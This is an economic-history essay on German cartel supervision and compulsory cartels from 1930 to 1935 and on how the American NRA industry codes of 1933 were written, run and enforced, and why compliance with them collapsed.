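The government wanted prices to fall faster. On 26 July 1930 the president issued an emergency decree that let the government annul a price agreement, or forbid its use, without going to the Cartel Court. The government could also cut import duties to expose a cartel to foreign competition. Unlike the ordinance of 1923, the decree covered unwritten agreements, price recommendations and threats against reluctant customers. At the authorities' request, the Cartel Court's president could impose unlimited fines on firms that disobeyed.

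The first measures dealt with prices that suppliers imposed on their customers. According to press reports, the linoleum producers told dealers what to charge for linoleum and also for brass rods and mouldings, which the dealers bought from other suppliers. In August 1930 the government annulled all clauses that set prices for other firms' goods. The Reich Economic Council, an advisory body with representatives of industry and commerce, had also asked for cheaper branded goods, especially food. In January 1931 the government told the makers of branded food and twelve other types of goods to cut their fixed retail prices by 10 percent or lose the right to enforce them.

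The same government also created new cartels. A decree of 1 December 1930, in a chapter on improving the market for farm products, provided for compulsory cartels in sugar and potato starch. The dairy industry followed in 1931. The sugar cartel was meant to organise German producers so that the country could make agreements with other sugar exporters. The agriculture minister controlled its domestic quotas and prices. Tschierschky notes that all of the 1923 ordinance except Article 8 applied to the sugar and starch cartels, so their members had no right to leave.

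The most drastic price measure came on 8 December 1931, when Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's government ordered all cartels to lower their prices by at least 10 percent from the level of 30 June. If a cartel had not done so by 1 January 1932, its price agreement became void and its members could sell as they pleased, even if they had promised to sell only through a central office. The coal and potash syndicates had to make the cut too, but they stayed in place. The decree also banned price increases without a minister's permission until July 1932. A new price commissioner could close businesses that charged too much for everyday goods, and shops had to put price tickets on bread and fresh meat.

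The cartels complied, as even Kronstein and Leighton acknowledge, though some used the decree to their advantage. The iron cartel offered a cut of 15 percent to customers who promised to buy from a single firm for two years. The decree probably worked better than Article 4 because officials only had to compare two prices, rather than prove that a particular cartel harmed the public, and the penalty followed automatically. But they measured the cut from the regular cartel price, so where members were already giving secret discounts, a cartel could lower its list prices by 10 percent without charging those customers less. The government also cut wages under the same programme, so consumers had less to spend.

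### The law of July 1933

Large and small German firms had opposed compulsory cartels before 1930. Schweitzer attributes their change of mind to the price wars of the Depression, when new competitors and internal quarrels threatened many cartels. Business organisations then asked the state to protect existing agreements. Hitler's government gave them two laws on 15 July 1933, a month after the United States adopted its own industry codes. The Nazi party dropped its programme's demand to nationalise trusts and cartels.

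The first law let the economics minister order a whole industry to form a cartel, or force outsiders into an existing one. He could do so if the industry was in particularly bad condition, negotiations for a voluntary cartel had failed, and compulsion seemed necessary for recovery. Members needed official consent to leave or dissolve the cartel. The minister could also forbid new plants and the expansion of old ones, since new capacity would have upset the quotas.

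Cartels were usually made compulsory because of outsiders, the firms that had not joined. A cartel could sue or fine a member that undercut the price, but it had no contract with an outsider. When loyal members cut their output to raise the price, outsiders could also sell more. The authorities later approved boycotts to make outsiders join, reasoning that weaker members could not afford the fall in prices that efficient outsiders would cause.

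The minister rarely had to order firms into a cartel. During the first four years of the Nazi regime, the authorities created about 120 compulsory cartels, but they mediated some 1,600 new cartel agreements between July 1933 and December 1936. Schweitzer explains that the threat of a compulsory cartel gave the mediators their influence. A firm that expected the minister to force it into a cartel could get better terms by joining first.

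Kronstein's *The Dynamics of German Cartels and Patents. II* reprints an order of July 1934 that put everyone who processed gems into one association. A committee of members fixed prices and terms of payment. The committee could send investigators to examine a member's books, and the member had to give them whatever information they needed, but could ask for a public accountant to do the examination instead. The members paid the cost of supervision, which the state could collect like a tax. The ordinance of 1923 had given no official the routine power of inspection that this committee of members held.

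Compulsory cartels appeared mostly in industries with many small firms, where voluntary agreements should fail according to cartel theory. The printing cartel had 14,000 members, of which 5,000 were one-man shops and only 133 had more than 300 workers. It based prices on average production costs. The government banned new investment in printing, and the industry's cartels bought the machines of small shops, whose owners could not buy new ones and had to close.

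The second law changed the ordinance of 1923 to require the Cartel Court to approve a boycott if the outsider lacked business knowledge or reliability. The main test of reliability was the outsider's price. At first this slowed boycotts, because the court had to examine the costs of both sides. Hjalmar Schacht, who became economics minister in 1934, then allowed a cartel with a permit to begin its boycott even if the outsider appealed. In a collection of 70 decisions from 1935, the court upheld the boycott in 59.

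Many firms outside the cartels did not survive. A cartel of coal dealers gave identity cards to approved firms, and dealers without a card could not expect to get coal. This drove about 2,000 of 54,000 dealers out of business between 1933 and 1935. A similar agreement in the radio trade reduced the number of small dealers from 60,000 to 37,000.

In March 1935 the Cartel Court ruled that once the authorities had forced some firms into a cartel, the firms that had joined voluntarily could no longer leave. Members still fought over quotas. Large companies bought or built plants to claim a bigger share, and the minister readily approved quota transfers that did not add to an industry's capacity. When small members refused to sell their plants, he could suspend the cartel until the larger firms had bought them out, then restore it.

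Officials were supposed to protect buyers by supervising prices. According to Schweitzer, the price commissioner appointed in November 1934 would call a price too high, the cartel's managers would propose another, and long negotiations would end in an officially approved monopoly price. The commissioner annulled very few agreements.

### Why supervision failed

Kronstein and Leighton wrote for American readers at a time when some business groups wanted the United States to replace its ban on cartels with European-style supervision. Kronstein, who had practised cartel law in Mannheim, was working for the Justice Department. He and Leighton concluded that supervision had failed wherever Europeans had tried it, and that the idea itself was flawed.

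Their argument starts with the standard officials must apply. Officials enforcing a ban need only show that firms have restricted competition, but those supervising cartels must decide whether each restriction serves the public interest, which the statutes did not define. A cartel in nitrogen fertiliser, for example, made farmers pay more, but its defenders said the profits paid for valuable research at the chemical company I. G. Farben. Judges had no staff to investigate such claims, so they tended to accept the cartels' own idea of a reasonable price. The ordinance also relied on dissatisfied members to protect the public by leaving their cartels, but a cartel could frighten these firms or pay them off. Over time, cartels came to benefit from powers the government had created to restrain them.

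The Depression, a possible alternative explanation, hardly fits the early record, because the restrictive rulings on withdrawal date from 1924 and the eight compromises from before the end of 1926. It does help explain why the state turned to compulsion. According to Schweitzer, German industry did not want compulsory cartels until the slump had brought price wars.

Weak political will is harder to separate from Kronstein and Leighton's explanation, since they also complain of a weak administrative policy. The state had an interest in high prices in at least one industry, since it owned 90 percent of German aluminium. When the government wanted lower prices in December 1931, it got a general cut within weeks. This suggests that officials could make cartels obey a simple rule if the government was determined. However, they had less power under the 1923 ordinance, at least if Tschierschky is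 right that the minister had to persuade a court first.

Kronstein and Leighton disputed the view that the Nazi state had corrupted a workable system. They argued that courts and agencies had begun to yield to cartels before the Nazis took power, and that Swiss courts approved similar boycotts in 1936 without a dictatorship. Their German evidence supports them on withdrawal and dissolution but is much weaker on boycotts. The steel decision of 1927 went against the cartel, and the main German ruling they cite for the reversal dates from March 1935, after the new law had required the court to help cartels against outsiders. The change of government therefore explains more of the reversal on boycotts than any flaw in the original ordinance does.

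Published accounts disagree about a Reichsgericht ruling of December 1931 on petrol stations in Düsseldorf. A station owner had sold below the cartel's price, and the cartel had told the other local stations to undersell him until he gave up. Schweitzer treats the ruling as a defeat for outsiders because it classed low prices as unfair competition. Kronstein and Leighton treat it as one of the last judicial protests against the cartels. They quote the opinion the Reichsgericht affirmed, in which the lower court condemned the cartel's campaign as a "brutal will to destroy". Their reading is therefore better supported, although cartels could later use a ban on destructive underselling against outsiders too.

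### Cartels and innovation

Defenders of cartels often claimed, as in the case of I. G. Farben, that stable profits paid for research. Donges tested this claim in *Cartel Membership and Innovativeness in Weimar Germany, 1924-1932*, using data on individual firms and measuring innovation by the number of high-value patents each firm received. The firms' markets ranged from complete cartel control to weak cartels or none, and firms in more heavily cartelised markets had significantly fewer such patents. Donges suggests that managers had less reason to pay for risky research when a cartel stabilised profits. More diversified firms tended to be more innovative.

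The result counts against the claim that cartels promoted research, but it is a correlation across firms, not a comparison of industries before and after they formed cartels. Standard products with settled technology are easier to cartelise and may also offer less to patent, so part of the difference could have existed without cartels. The difference may also be small, even if it is statistically significant.

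## Who wrote and ran the American industry codes of 1933

In June 1933, a month before Germany's law on compulsory cartels, the United States suspended its ban on cartels. The Depression had left American steelmakers running at 15 percent of capacity or less the previous winter. Many politicians and businessmen blamed "ruinous" competition for the slump, and they remembered the industrial cooperation of the First World War as a success. President Franklin Roosevelt planned to let each industry write its own rules, which would become law when he signed them.

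### The bargain between government and industry

The U.S. Congress, in *An Act To encourage national industrial recovery, to foster fair competition* (1933), better known as the National Industrial Recovery Act, gave the president the power for two years to approve codes of fair competition. A trade association could draft a code and ask the president to approve it. An approved code applied to the whole industry, including firms that had opposed it. Firms that followed the code were exempt from the antitrust laws. The president could also restrict imports that undermined a code, write a code for an industry that had none, and change or cancel any code he had approved.

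The cotton textile industry produced the first code, which took effect on 17 July 1933. When Roosevelt signed it, 23 percent of the industry had not subscribed. Time magazine, in *One Month; One Code*, reported that these firms had until the starting date to agree or be forced in.

In return for the antitrust exemption, employers had to accept minimum wages, maximum hours and workers' right to bargain collectively. Every code had to raise the industry's average wage, as Taylor and Klein note, because officials believed that better-paid workers would buy more and revive production. Average pay rose from 35 to 43 cents an hour in the first year. The agency in charge, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), acknowledged this exchange. In the letter printed with its *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry* (1933), the official who recommended approval wrote that the price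 rules would bring steelmakers substantial advantages "in partial compensation for increased labor costs".

Congress allowed the president to approve a code only if the association truly represented its industry and the code was not designed to promote monopolies or oppress small enterprises. It also barred any code from permitting "monopolies or monopolistic practices", but did not explain how competitors could agree on prices or output without engaging in such practices.

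### What the codes contained

Taylor and Klein count 765 codes and supplements. More than 400 of them required open price filing, so each firm had to file its prices with the code authority and give notice before changing them. The code authority was the committee, made up mostly of industry members, that administered the code. The NRA generally disapproved of outright price-fixing, but Taylor explains in *Cartels or Fair Competition?* that price filing could have much the same result. When a firm announces a lower price, its rivals can match it before the firm wins any new customers.

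Steelmakers had to announce price cuts ten days ahead, which gave rivals time to respond before a cut took effect. In the first section's example, the cheating firm profited for at least one period before its rivals reacted. A steelmaker that announced its cut might not earn the extra profit for even a day. It could still offer secret discounts, but these violated the code.

The steel official expected much of the industry's gain to come from ending such discounts. Steel executives had told the government that they would gain nothing by raising prices. The official thought they meant their published prices, which competition had often kept them from collecting. If the code ended concessions, customers would pay more even if the published price stayed the same.

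Other rules dealt with output and capacity. By Taylor's count, 91 codes set production quotas. The steel industry decided it did not need quotas yet, but it forbade members to start building new blast furnaces or open hearth or Bessemer steel capacity until demand exceeded what existing plants could supply. Hosiery makers had to report their shipments every week and, every month, their production, costs, stocks, wages, working hours and changes in equipment, which could reveal that a firm was preparing to expand. Some codes went into odd detail. Handkerchief makers could not describe a whipped edge as a "Hand Rolled Hem", and ice companies could not entice away a competitor's employees.

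Taylor picked one code at random from several hundred, and it was the code for wood-cased pencils. The Lead Pencil Institute, a trade association, had submitted it in August 1933, complaining that producers of cheap pencils were driving quality makers out of business. The code capped each firm's share of sales and gave no share to new capacity. Existing firms could expand only after the industry had run at 80 percent of capacity for six months. At the time, the industry was running at 35 percent, so output would first have to more than double. Firms had to report their production, orders, shipments, inventory and prices every month, and an accountant from the institute was to audit them every quarter. American export associations, by comparison, filed no output figures in their yearly statements.

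### Votes and reports in the steel industry

Businessmen dominated the drafting of the codes, according to the Social Welfare History Project's *National Industrial Recovery Act (1933)*. Industry executives generally enforced them as well. The American Iron and Steel Institute, the trade association that presented the steel code, also administered it through its board of directors.

A steel company joined the code by signing a letter of assent. Companies that did not sign still had to obey it but could not vote. Each member had one vote for every full $500,000 of its domestic sales in the previous calendar year, with a minimum of one vote. An amendment needed 75 percent of all the votes that members could cast, and a meeting could do business only if members with 75 percent of the votes were present.

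Around 1929, U.S. Steel had about 43 percent of the country's steel capacity and Bethlehem Steel about 15 percent, according to Time. If domestic sales came to $1 billion and divided in the same proportions, there would be 2,000 votes, ignoring rounding: 860 for U.S. Steel, 300 for Bethlehem and 840 for everyone else. An amendment would need 1,500 votes. The other companies, including Bethlehem, would have only 1,140 together, so U.S. Steel could block any amendment. It could also stop a meeting from doing business by staying away. To pass an amendment, U.S. Steel and Bethlehem together would still need 340 votes from other companies. U.S. Steel's share of sales may have differed from its share of capacity, but anything above 25 percent was enough for a veto.

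The members could vote only on amendments that the board of directors had proposed, and the board made most of the other decisions. Its interpretation of the code was final, and it settled disputes about how many votes a company had. It could also investigate a member's price. If the directors thought the price was unfairly low given the cost of production, they could order the company to raise it, and set the price themselves if the company did not. They could not set it above the price of any other member, but this limit was weak because it excluded prices that were under investigation or the subject of a complaint, and any member could file a complaint.

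The board had 32 directors. Time later reported that the institute had chosen Eugene Grace of Bethlehem as its president and Tom Girdler of Republic Steel as vice president, and that from then on only an industry executive could be president.

Companies sent the institute's secretary their figures on production, shipments, sales and unfilled orders for the board's use. The board could have its own accountants check the figures against a company's books. It could not ask for trade secrets or customers' names, and it was supposed to publish confidential figures only in combined form. But when the directors investigated a price, they could demand to know what the product cost to make. A director who ran a steel company could therefore learn a competitor's costs, but a competitor without a seat on the board had no similar access to his.

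The government could send the head of the NRA and one or two representatives to the board's meetings. They could inspect the records and make recommendations, but they had no vote. The code barred them from having or representing "interests antagonistic to the interests of members of the Industry", which probably ruled out a union official or a large buyer of steel. The board needed the president's approval to impose production quotas, but when it set a company's price, it only had to notify him of the decision and its reasons.

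### How the government reviewed the codes

An industry submitted its draft to one of the NRA's deputy administrators, who judged whether it fairly represented small firms, large firms, workers and consumers. After a public hearing, the code went to General Hugh Johnson, the head of the NRA, and then to the president. More than 700 applications arrived within the first six weeks, or about 17 a day. Taylor and Klein cite Donald Brand, a historian of the NRA, who wrote that officials could not review every provision, and that the early codes therefore came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

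The steel code took five weeks from presentation to approval, and the review changed it. At the hearing, the industry withdrew a much-criticized section on employee representation plans. The final version also gave the government's representatives the right to attend board meetings and receive statistics.

The price rules survived protests from several parties. Steelmakers had to quote most prices as a base price at a listed town, called a basing point, plus the rail freight from that town to the customer. A mill outside the listed towns had to charge freight from the nearest basing point, even if the customer was next door. If a mill shipped more cheaply by water, it could pass on only as much of the saving as the board allowed. The reviewing official found that the protesters had not proved their case, but recommended a 90-day trial so the government could watch how the code worked. After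 the trial, the code would continue unless the president or the members ended it.

### The Darrow board

By early 1934, small manufacturers were complaining that the codes' minimum prices reflected what larger companies charged. Many of them could compete only by charging less. *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010) describes how Johnson and Senator Gerald Nye, one of the NRA's main critics, agreed to set up a board to hear such complaints. Its chairman was Clarence Darrow, the most famous lawyer in the country. Johnson expected the board to report to him, but Darrow went to Roosevelt, whose order of 7 March 1934 had it report directly to the White House. The board was to find out whether any code promoted monopolies or oppressed small enterprises, and to recommend changes.

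In less than four months the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and examined 34 codes, which covered more than half of the workers under NRA codes. In the U.S. Senate's *Investigation of National Recovery Administration*, Darrow testified that when the board seemed likely to be shut down, it chose the most important codes, such as those for steel, oil and motion pictures.

The motion picture code drew the most complaints, and the board wrote that small companies in that industry were "cruelly oppressed". In its third report, the board concluded that virtually all 34 codes had let "the more powerful and more profitable interests" gain or extend control of an industry.

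Johnson, furious, wrote to Roosevelt that the board had passed judgment "after a few hours of cavalier inquiry and prejudiced and one-sided testimony" on codes that had taken the NRA days and weeks to negotiate. He also complained that the board spoke of monopolistic practices in general without saying where they occurred, and recommended abolishing it. Darrow made Johnson's task easier by signing a separate report that called for socialised ownership of industry. Roosevelt abolished the board on 30 June 1934.

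Johnson was defending his own agency, but others shared his criticism of the board's methods. John Sinclair, a banker on the board, refused to sign the first report because the board had hired no professional research staff and had heard mostly one side. In 1935 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, also found the board poorly equipped to gather and analyse evidence, though it credited the board with forcing the NRA to re-examine the codes. The board's counsel said in its defence that Darrow, unlike the NRA, notified code authorities of the hearings and let them cross-examine witnesses.

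The board started from complaints and picked the largest industries, so its findings cannot show how common oppression was among the several hundred codes. Its conclusion about control is easier to believe, at least for steel, because the rules that favoured the largest companies were written into the code. This does not establish whether small firms lost business because of those rules.

Later economic research does not settle whether the codes hurt small firms. Taylor analysed monthly data from 1927 to 1937 and found that the codes had no significant effect on prices or on the output of durable goods, after allowing for wages, government spending and other factors. Michael Weinstein had earlier estimated that the codes raised prices by about 14 percent a year and lowered national output by 3 to 6 percent. Both results concern totals and averages, and total output could have stayed the same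 even if large firms had taken a tenth of the market from small ones. In *Deconstructing the Monolith* (2019), Taylor finds that the codes' effects differed widely between industries and over time, so small firms may have lost heavily under some codes and gained under others.

### How large members can set the terms

Production quotas often protect firms that are already large. Suppose a new company with low costs has 2 percent of the market and would reach 6 percent in open competition. If its quota is based on its past sales, it stays at 2 percent, and its larger rivals keep the customers it would have won.

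The effect of a rule against selling below cost depends on how the code authority calculates cost. Suppose a well-known manufacturer sells a fishing reel for $10, and a small competitor makes a similar one for $7.50 and sells it for $9. If the rule refers to each firm's own cost, the competitor can keep its price. But the fishing tackle code banned prices below the "reasonable cost of production and distribution". If the code authority averaged costs across the industry, added a generous allowance for overheads and arrived at $10, the competitor would have to raise its price to $10. Customers who had chosen the lesser-known reel because it was cheaper would then have no reason to buy it.

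A minimum price can help a small firm whose larger competitor has lower costs, such as a village shop that a chain store would otherwise undercut. Large firms benefit more reliably when they also control how the minimum is calculated. They have more votes if votes depend on sales, and they can more easily spare executives for committees and accountants for cost studies.

Wage rules can also favor some competitors over others. The steel code's minimum wage was 25 cents an hour in most of the South, compared with 40 cents in Pittsburgh. But the NRA estimated that these minimums were 35 to 80 percent above early 1933 wages in the South and only 22 percent above them in Pittsburgh. The southern companies were already in worse financial condition, and one had defaulted on its bonds.

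Control of the data makes the other rules more effective. A committee that sees unfilled orders can tell which company is gaining customers, and if it also sees costs, it knows how far that company could still cut its price. It can then investigate the price or tighten the definition of cost. The same reports help the committee catch cheats, so abolishing the reports would make the agreement harder to enforce. The government could instead have independent officials collect the figures and give competitors only the totals.

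In a voluntary cartel, a small firm that dislikes its quota can stay outside and undercut the members, so the large members may have to offer it better terms. The American codes also bound firms that stayed outside, which gave large members less reason to make concessions to them.

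## How the American industry codes were enforced and why compliance collapsed

The American codes bound firms that had never wanted them, so the government had to enforce them. People in the 1930s called it chiseling when a firm secretly broke an industry agreement by cutting prices or wages or by producing too much. The National Industrial Recovery Act made this a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both, and each day of violation counted as a new offence. Taylor and Klein calculate that $500 would have paid for 1,250 hours of work at the suggested minimum wage of 40 cents an hour, which was a lot of money for a small firm.

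### The Blue Eagle

The government hoped it would rarely need the courts. It relied mainly on the Blue Eagle, an emblem with the slogan "We Do Our Part" that complying firms could display in their windows, on their products and in their advertisements. The government asked the public to shop only at firms that displayed the emblem, and a firm that broke its code could lose it.

The Blue Eagle emblem appeared in late July 1933, before most industries had a code. To fill the gap, Roosevelt asked every employer to sign a temporary pledge to limit working hours and pay at least 35 to 40 cents an hour. Firms that signed collected their emblems at the post office. In *Buy Now! Buy Here!*, Taylor describes how owners of one-person shops asked for the emblem because they feared a boycott, even though they had no employees and so nothing to pledge. By November, according to Hugh Johnson of the NRA,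 96 percent of commercial and industrial firms had signed the pledge or come under a code. Shoppers could sign their own pledge and receive a lapel pin.

Johnson called the loss of the emblem "more severe than any puny fine". The NRA could withdraw an emblem without going to court, and customers who left a firm that broke the code would presumably go to competitors that still had their emblems. Taylor and Klein call the competitors' gain the good-patriot effect. Loyal firms could earn more by reporting the cheat and keeping to the code than by starting a price war.

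All this depended on customers caring about the emblem. The best-known test came when the Ford Motor Company refused to sign the automobile code. Henry Ford apparently objected to opening the company's books to the code authority and to recognising the right to unionise. Newspapers attacked him, and Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine announced that they would stop buying Ford cars, but the company kept its share of the American market. Taylor thinks this proves little about ordinary firms, because the press had widely reported that Ford's wages and hours were already better than the code required. Shoppers knew much less about a local laundry or restaurant and had to rely on the emblem.

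### One complaint from start to finish

Michael Goodman ran a silk firm with 24 workers in Souderton, Pennsylvania. On 14 December 1933, an employee complained that Goodman was paying less than the code's minimum wage. Taylor reconstructs the case from government files.

Complaints of this kind went to the NRA's Compliance Division, which dated from October 1933 and had 54 state and branch offices with about 1,400 staff. Each office had one director for labor rules and another for trade practices, such as pricing. The relevant director was supposed to send a field officer to investigate and persuade the owner to comply. If that failed, the director invited the owner to the office to discuss the case. Goodman's state director seems to have done little before passing the file to Washington.

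The next step was a closed hearing in Washington, which the accused could attend. Officials were not supposed to reveal who had complained. Goodman's hearing took place on 4 October 1934, almost ten months after the complaint, and officials found him in violation of the code. An owner who had violated the code could normally settle by paying the missing wages and signing a promise to comply. Goodman agreed to pay the code wage from then on but said he could not afford the back pay.

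After three months of letters, the NRA ordered Goodman to stop displaying the Blue Eagle. Owners usually received such orders by telegram, with instructions to hand in their emblems at the post office. Withdrawing the emblem was the only penalty the NRA could impose itself. On 18 January 1935 it referred the case to its Litigation Division, whose lawyers could ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission to prosecute. The lawyers asked the state office whether Goodman was still underpaying his workers. They learned that he had complied since the hearing and was close to financial ruin, and they closed the case on 1 March.

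The NRA took ten months to get Goodman to comply, and he kept what he had saved on wages. An owner who knew how slowly the system worked could pay low wages until the hearing, then promise to obey.

Complaints about prices and output went first to the code authority, whose members were often the accused firm's competitors. The Supreme Instruments Company of Greenwood, Mississippi, refused to file its prices with the electrical manufacturers' code authority. It called filing "suicidal" because one of the authority's officers was its main competitor. It also said it belonged under a different code, with a longer working week. The NRA pursued the company for almost a year and took away its Blue Eagle. In March 1935 the NRA's lawyers concluded that Supreme was probably right about the code, and they dropped the case.

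Inspections by code authorities could also uncover violations that companies left out of their reports. In April 1934 the hat makers' authority sent an investigator to the Adamstown Hat Company in Pennsylvania, where the payroll showed every employee working exactly 40 hours a week, the legal maximum. The investigator left his notes where the company's secretary could read them and went to the bathroom. When he came back, the nervous secretary produced a second set of books, which showed that six employees had worked more than 100 hours in two weeks. The company paid the back wages and complied.

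Workers who complained risked retaliation, even though the NRA promised to keep their names secret. In Louisiana, an employer threatened to make the whole shop suffer unless whoever had complained came forward, then fired the employee who did. Roosevelt had just forbidden such dismissals by executive order. The state office pressed for prosecution for months, but no one prosecuted the employer, and the worker never got the job back.

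### What became of the complaints

Few complaints led to any punishment, as Taylor and Klein's figures for the whole life of the NRA show.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Complaints processed by state and branch offices | 155,102 |
| Valid complaints handled there by persuasion and threats | 88,872 |
| Cases referred to Washington | 7,136 |
| Cases passed to the Litigation Division | 2,064 |
| Cases that reached a court | 564 |

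About one complaint in 275 reached a court. Officials in Washington ordered the removal of 1,795 Blue Eagles, and state and local offices ordered the rest of the 2,914 removals. District courts decided 60 cases and ruled for the NRA in 42. Most of its other successes were settlements before trial, and few owners went to prison.

Persuasion worked better than these figures suggest. *History of the Compliance Division* (Galvin, Reinstein and Campbell, 1936), which compiled the agency records used in Taylor's book, counts slightly more complaints, about 166,000. It records that the firm came into compliance in roughly two thirds of the cases where state offices confirmed a violation. Visits by field officers settled 58 percent of the successful labor cases, while letters settled only 15 percent. But about 37,000 violators never complied, and most of them went unpunished.

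Most complaints concerned wages and hours. The trade-practice cases, which are closer to ordinary cartel cheating, contained 41,197 alleged violations. The two most common types, breaches of the price-filing rules (9,313) and failures to send statistics to the code authority (7,298), made up 40 percent of the total. Many firms were thus evading the reports that were supposed to reveal cheating. Sales below cost accounted for another 5,454 alleged violations.

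Only 84 complaints concerned production limits such as quotas. This does not show that firms respected their quotas, because relatively few codes had them and secret shipments are harder to notice than missing reports.

### When compliance pays

Taylor and Klein describe a firm's choice with a single condition. A firm complies if

π* − γ ≥ πᵈ − θ₁BE − θ₂F

π* is the firm's profit when everyone keeps to the code, before subtracting the cost of compliance, γ, which is mostly higher wages. πᵈ is its profit if it cheats while the others comply. BE is the business it expects to lose if its Blue Eagle is taken away, and F is the cost of a fine or prison term. θ₁ and θ₂ are the firm's estimates of the probabilities of these two losses, respectively.

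In a hypothetical example, a firm earns 100 under the code, minus compliance costs of 10, or 130 by cheating. The emblem is worth 80 to the firm, and the fine for cheating is 20. Compliance leaves the firm with 90, so cheating pays unless the expected sanctions are at least 40. If the firm believes that cheating carries a 50% chance of losing the emblem and a 10% chance of a fine, the expected sanctions are 40 + 2 = 42, and it complies. If it comes to believe that the chance of losing the emblem is only 20%, the expected sanctions fall to 16 + 2 = 18, and it cheats.

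In this example the fine is too small to matter much, since 20 would be only half of what is needed even if the fine were certain to be imposed. The emblem can also fail while officials are still strict. If customers lose interest and the emblem's value falls from 80 to 30, a 0.5 chance of losing it brings the expected sanctions to only 17.

In the first section's discount-factor example, compliance depended on the future profits a cheat would lose when the cartel collapsed. Here the government and customers punish cheating, so even a firm that doesn't care about the future may comply. Taylor and Klein also model firms that meet repeatedly, and the same factors help or hurt compliance. Cheating also becomes more tempting when demand is weak, as it was in 1933.

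The chances in the condition are each firm's own estimates. Suppose firms agree that the chance of a fine is 0.1 but disagree about the chance of losing the emblem. With the invented numbers, a firm complies if it puts that chance at 0.475 or more. Firms with lower estimates cheat first. The others then see the cheaters keep their emblems, lower their own estimates, and may start cheating too. Compliance can collapse this way even if officials are no more lenient than before.

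### The compliance crisis of 1934

No firm lost its emblem in the first ten weeks. In October 1933 Johnson ordered Theodore Rahutis, a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, to surrender his emblem. All forty of his employees had complained, including one who earned 14 cents an hour. Rahutis promised "immediate steps" to regain his standing, and newspapers across the country carried the story. The NRA's Detroit office reported that the publicity had an excellent effect.

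The effect did not last. In Knoxville, a grocer named Charles Mynatt had already returned his Blue Eagle because his competitors were cheating without punishment. He said he had to cut wages to compete with them. On 27 November, 17 of the 20 restaurants in Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, gave up their Blue Eagles together, saying the restaurant code would ruin them. They had little to fear from a boycott because customers had only three other restaurants to choose from.

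A few days later, the compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because Washington had done nothing about the violators it had reported. The board estimated that only 30 percent of local firms were complying, though nearly all of them displayed the Blue Eagle. The board in Lowell, Massachusetts, resigned soon afterwards for similar reasons. Shoppers in a city like Lincoln had no reason to look for the emblem if most of the firms displaying it were breaking their codes.

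Firms that complied with the codes could not enforce them in court themselves. In December 1933 a federal judge ruled that a dry cleaner's competitors could not sue him under the act for allegedly violating his code, and that only the Justice Department could. German cartels had long been able to sue disloyal members, but complying American firms had to wait for government lawyers, who were reluctant to act. Johnson disliked lawsuits, and his lawyers feared that a court would strike down the whole system. Also in December 1933, they asked the Justice Department to postpone the prosecution of William Belcher, an Alabama lumber producer accused of paying 15 cents an hour.

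In March 1934 the NRA finally created its Litigation Division, which employed over a hundred lawyers. In a memo, its director, Blackwell Smith, called his approach "Machiavellian": he wanted to punish a few well-known chiselers as publicly as possible, so that punishment would seem common. The NRA had already tried this. On 28 February, Cornelia Pinchot, the wife of Pennsylvania's governor, said that sweatshops in hundreds of the state's towns were displaying Blue Eagle emblems. The next day the NRA called for twelve large firms to lose their emblems and referred eleven of the cases for prosecution. The lawyers also preferred friendly courts. When district courts ruled on whether the act was constitutional, 80 percent of Democratic judges sided with the NRA and 71 percent of Republican judges ruled against it.

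Complaints about trade practices still rose, and peaked in April and May. The NRA's Chicago office had reported in March that removing a firm's emblem no longer hurt its business. In Santa Clara County, California, a dry cleaner who had lost his emblem cut the price of cleaning and pressing a suit to 29 cents, and his business grew greatly.

David Mason, executive officer of the lumber code authority, watched the same thing happen in his industry. Most producers complied for many months because they feared what the government would do. A few did not, and when nothing happened to them, they became "more brazen and outspoken" and encouraged their neighbors to do the same. By June 1934 the lumber code had almost no effect. Mason thought the government should have prosecuted the first violators immediately.

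Taylor and Klein conclude that firms overestimated the risk of punishment in 1933 and corrected their estimates over the following winter. The legal penalties had not changed, and Taylor and Klein believe the real chance of being fined had not either. If anything, the government became stricter in the spring of 1934, just as compliance was collapsing. They also rule out interest rates as a cause, because rates fell slightly between July 1933 and April 1934, which should have made firms more patient.

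### Testing the explanation

To measure what the Blue Eagle emblem was worth to firms, Taylor and Klein looked at the first 25 advertisements in each of eight newspapers every Thursday from August 1933 to June 1935. Advertisers could choose whether to include the emblem, and presumably did so only if it impressed customers. In September and October 1933, up to 44 percent of the advertisements carried it. The share had fallen to about 22 percent by January 1934 and around 5 percent a year later. Individual companies such as Fanny Farmer Candies used the emblem regularly and then stopped, so the decline did not come only from a change in who was advertising.

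They then compared these shares with monthly output in 66 industries from 1927 to 1937 and with hourly earnings in 30 of them. They allowed for the money supply, government spending and revenue, a general trend, unused capacity and lasting differences among industries. A code that worked as a cartel should have slowed output growth. While a code was in force, monthly output growth was about 0.6 percentage points below normal. Between July 1933 and a code's approval, monthly output growth was 1.2 points below normal, while real hourly earnings grew 2.7 points a month faster than normal. Once a code was in force, earnings growth did not differ significantly from normal.

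Both effects were stronger when the emblem was more popular. Taylor and Klein estimate that output under a code grew about 1.5 points a month more slowly than normal when 22 percent of advertisements carried the emblem, and about 0.7 points faster than normal when 5 percent did. This is consistent with firms restricting output while they feared losing the emblem and stopping when they no longer did.

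The test is weaker than one would expect with 66 industries, because it uses the same monthly national figure for the emblem's popularity in every industry, and the codes lasted less than two years. Anything else that changed nationally between late 1933 and 1935 could produce the same pattern. Taylor and Klein also acknowledge that the emblem may instead have lost its value because the cartels were falling apart.

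They add that weeks with more trade-practice complaints tended to have fewer emblems in advertisements (a correlation of −0.61). But the number of complaints depends on how many people think complaining is worthwhile, as well as on how many firms cheat. The letters from local offices and Mason's account of the lumber industry are at least as persuasive, because they describe firms watching others go unpunished.

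### Differences between firms and between codes

The economist Barbara Alexander (1997) put more weight on differences in costs. A firm with low costs gains more by undercutting its rivals, and according to Alexander such firms resumed price competition as soon as they realised they could. Using changes in the size of establishments between 1929 and 1933 as a rough measure of cost differences, Alexander found that profits rose less in industries with larger differences. In the macaroni industry, for example, G. G. Hoskins, who headed the code, begged officials throughout 1934 to prosecute large companies accused of breaking its price rules. NRA departments gave conflicting opinions on whether those rules were legal. In January 1935 Hoskins wrote that members had come to believe that all the promises of enforcement "have been false".

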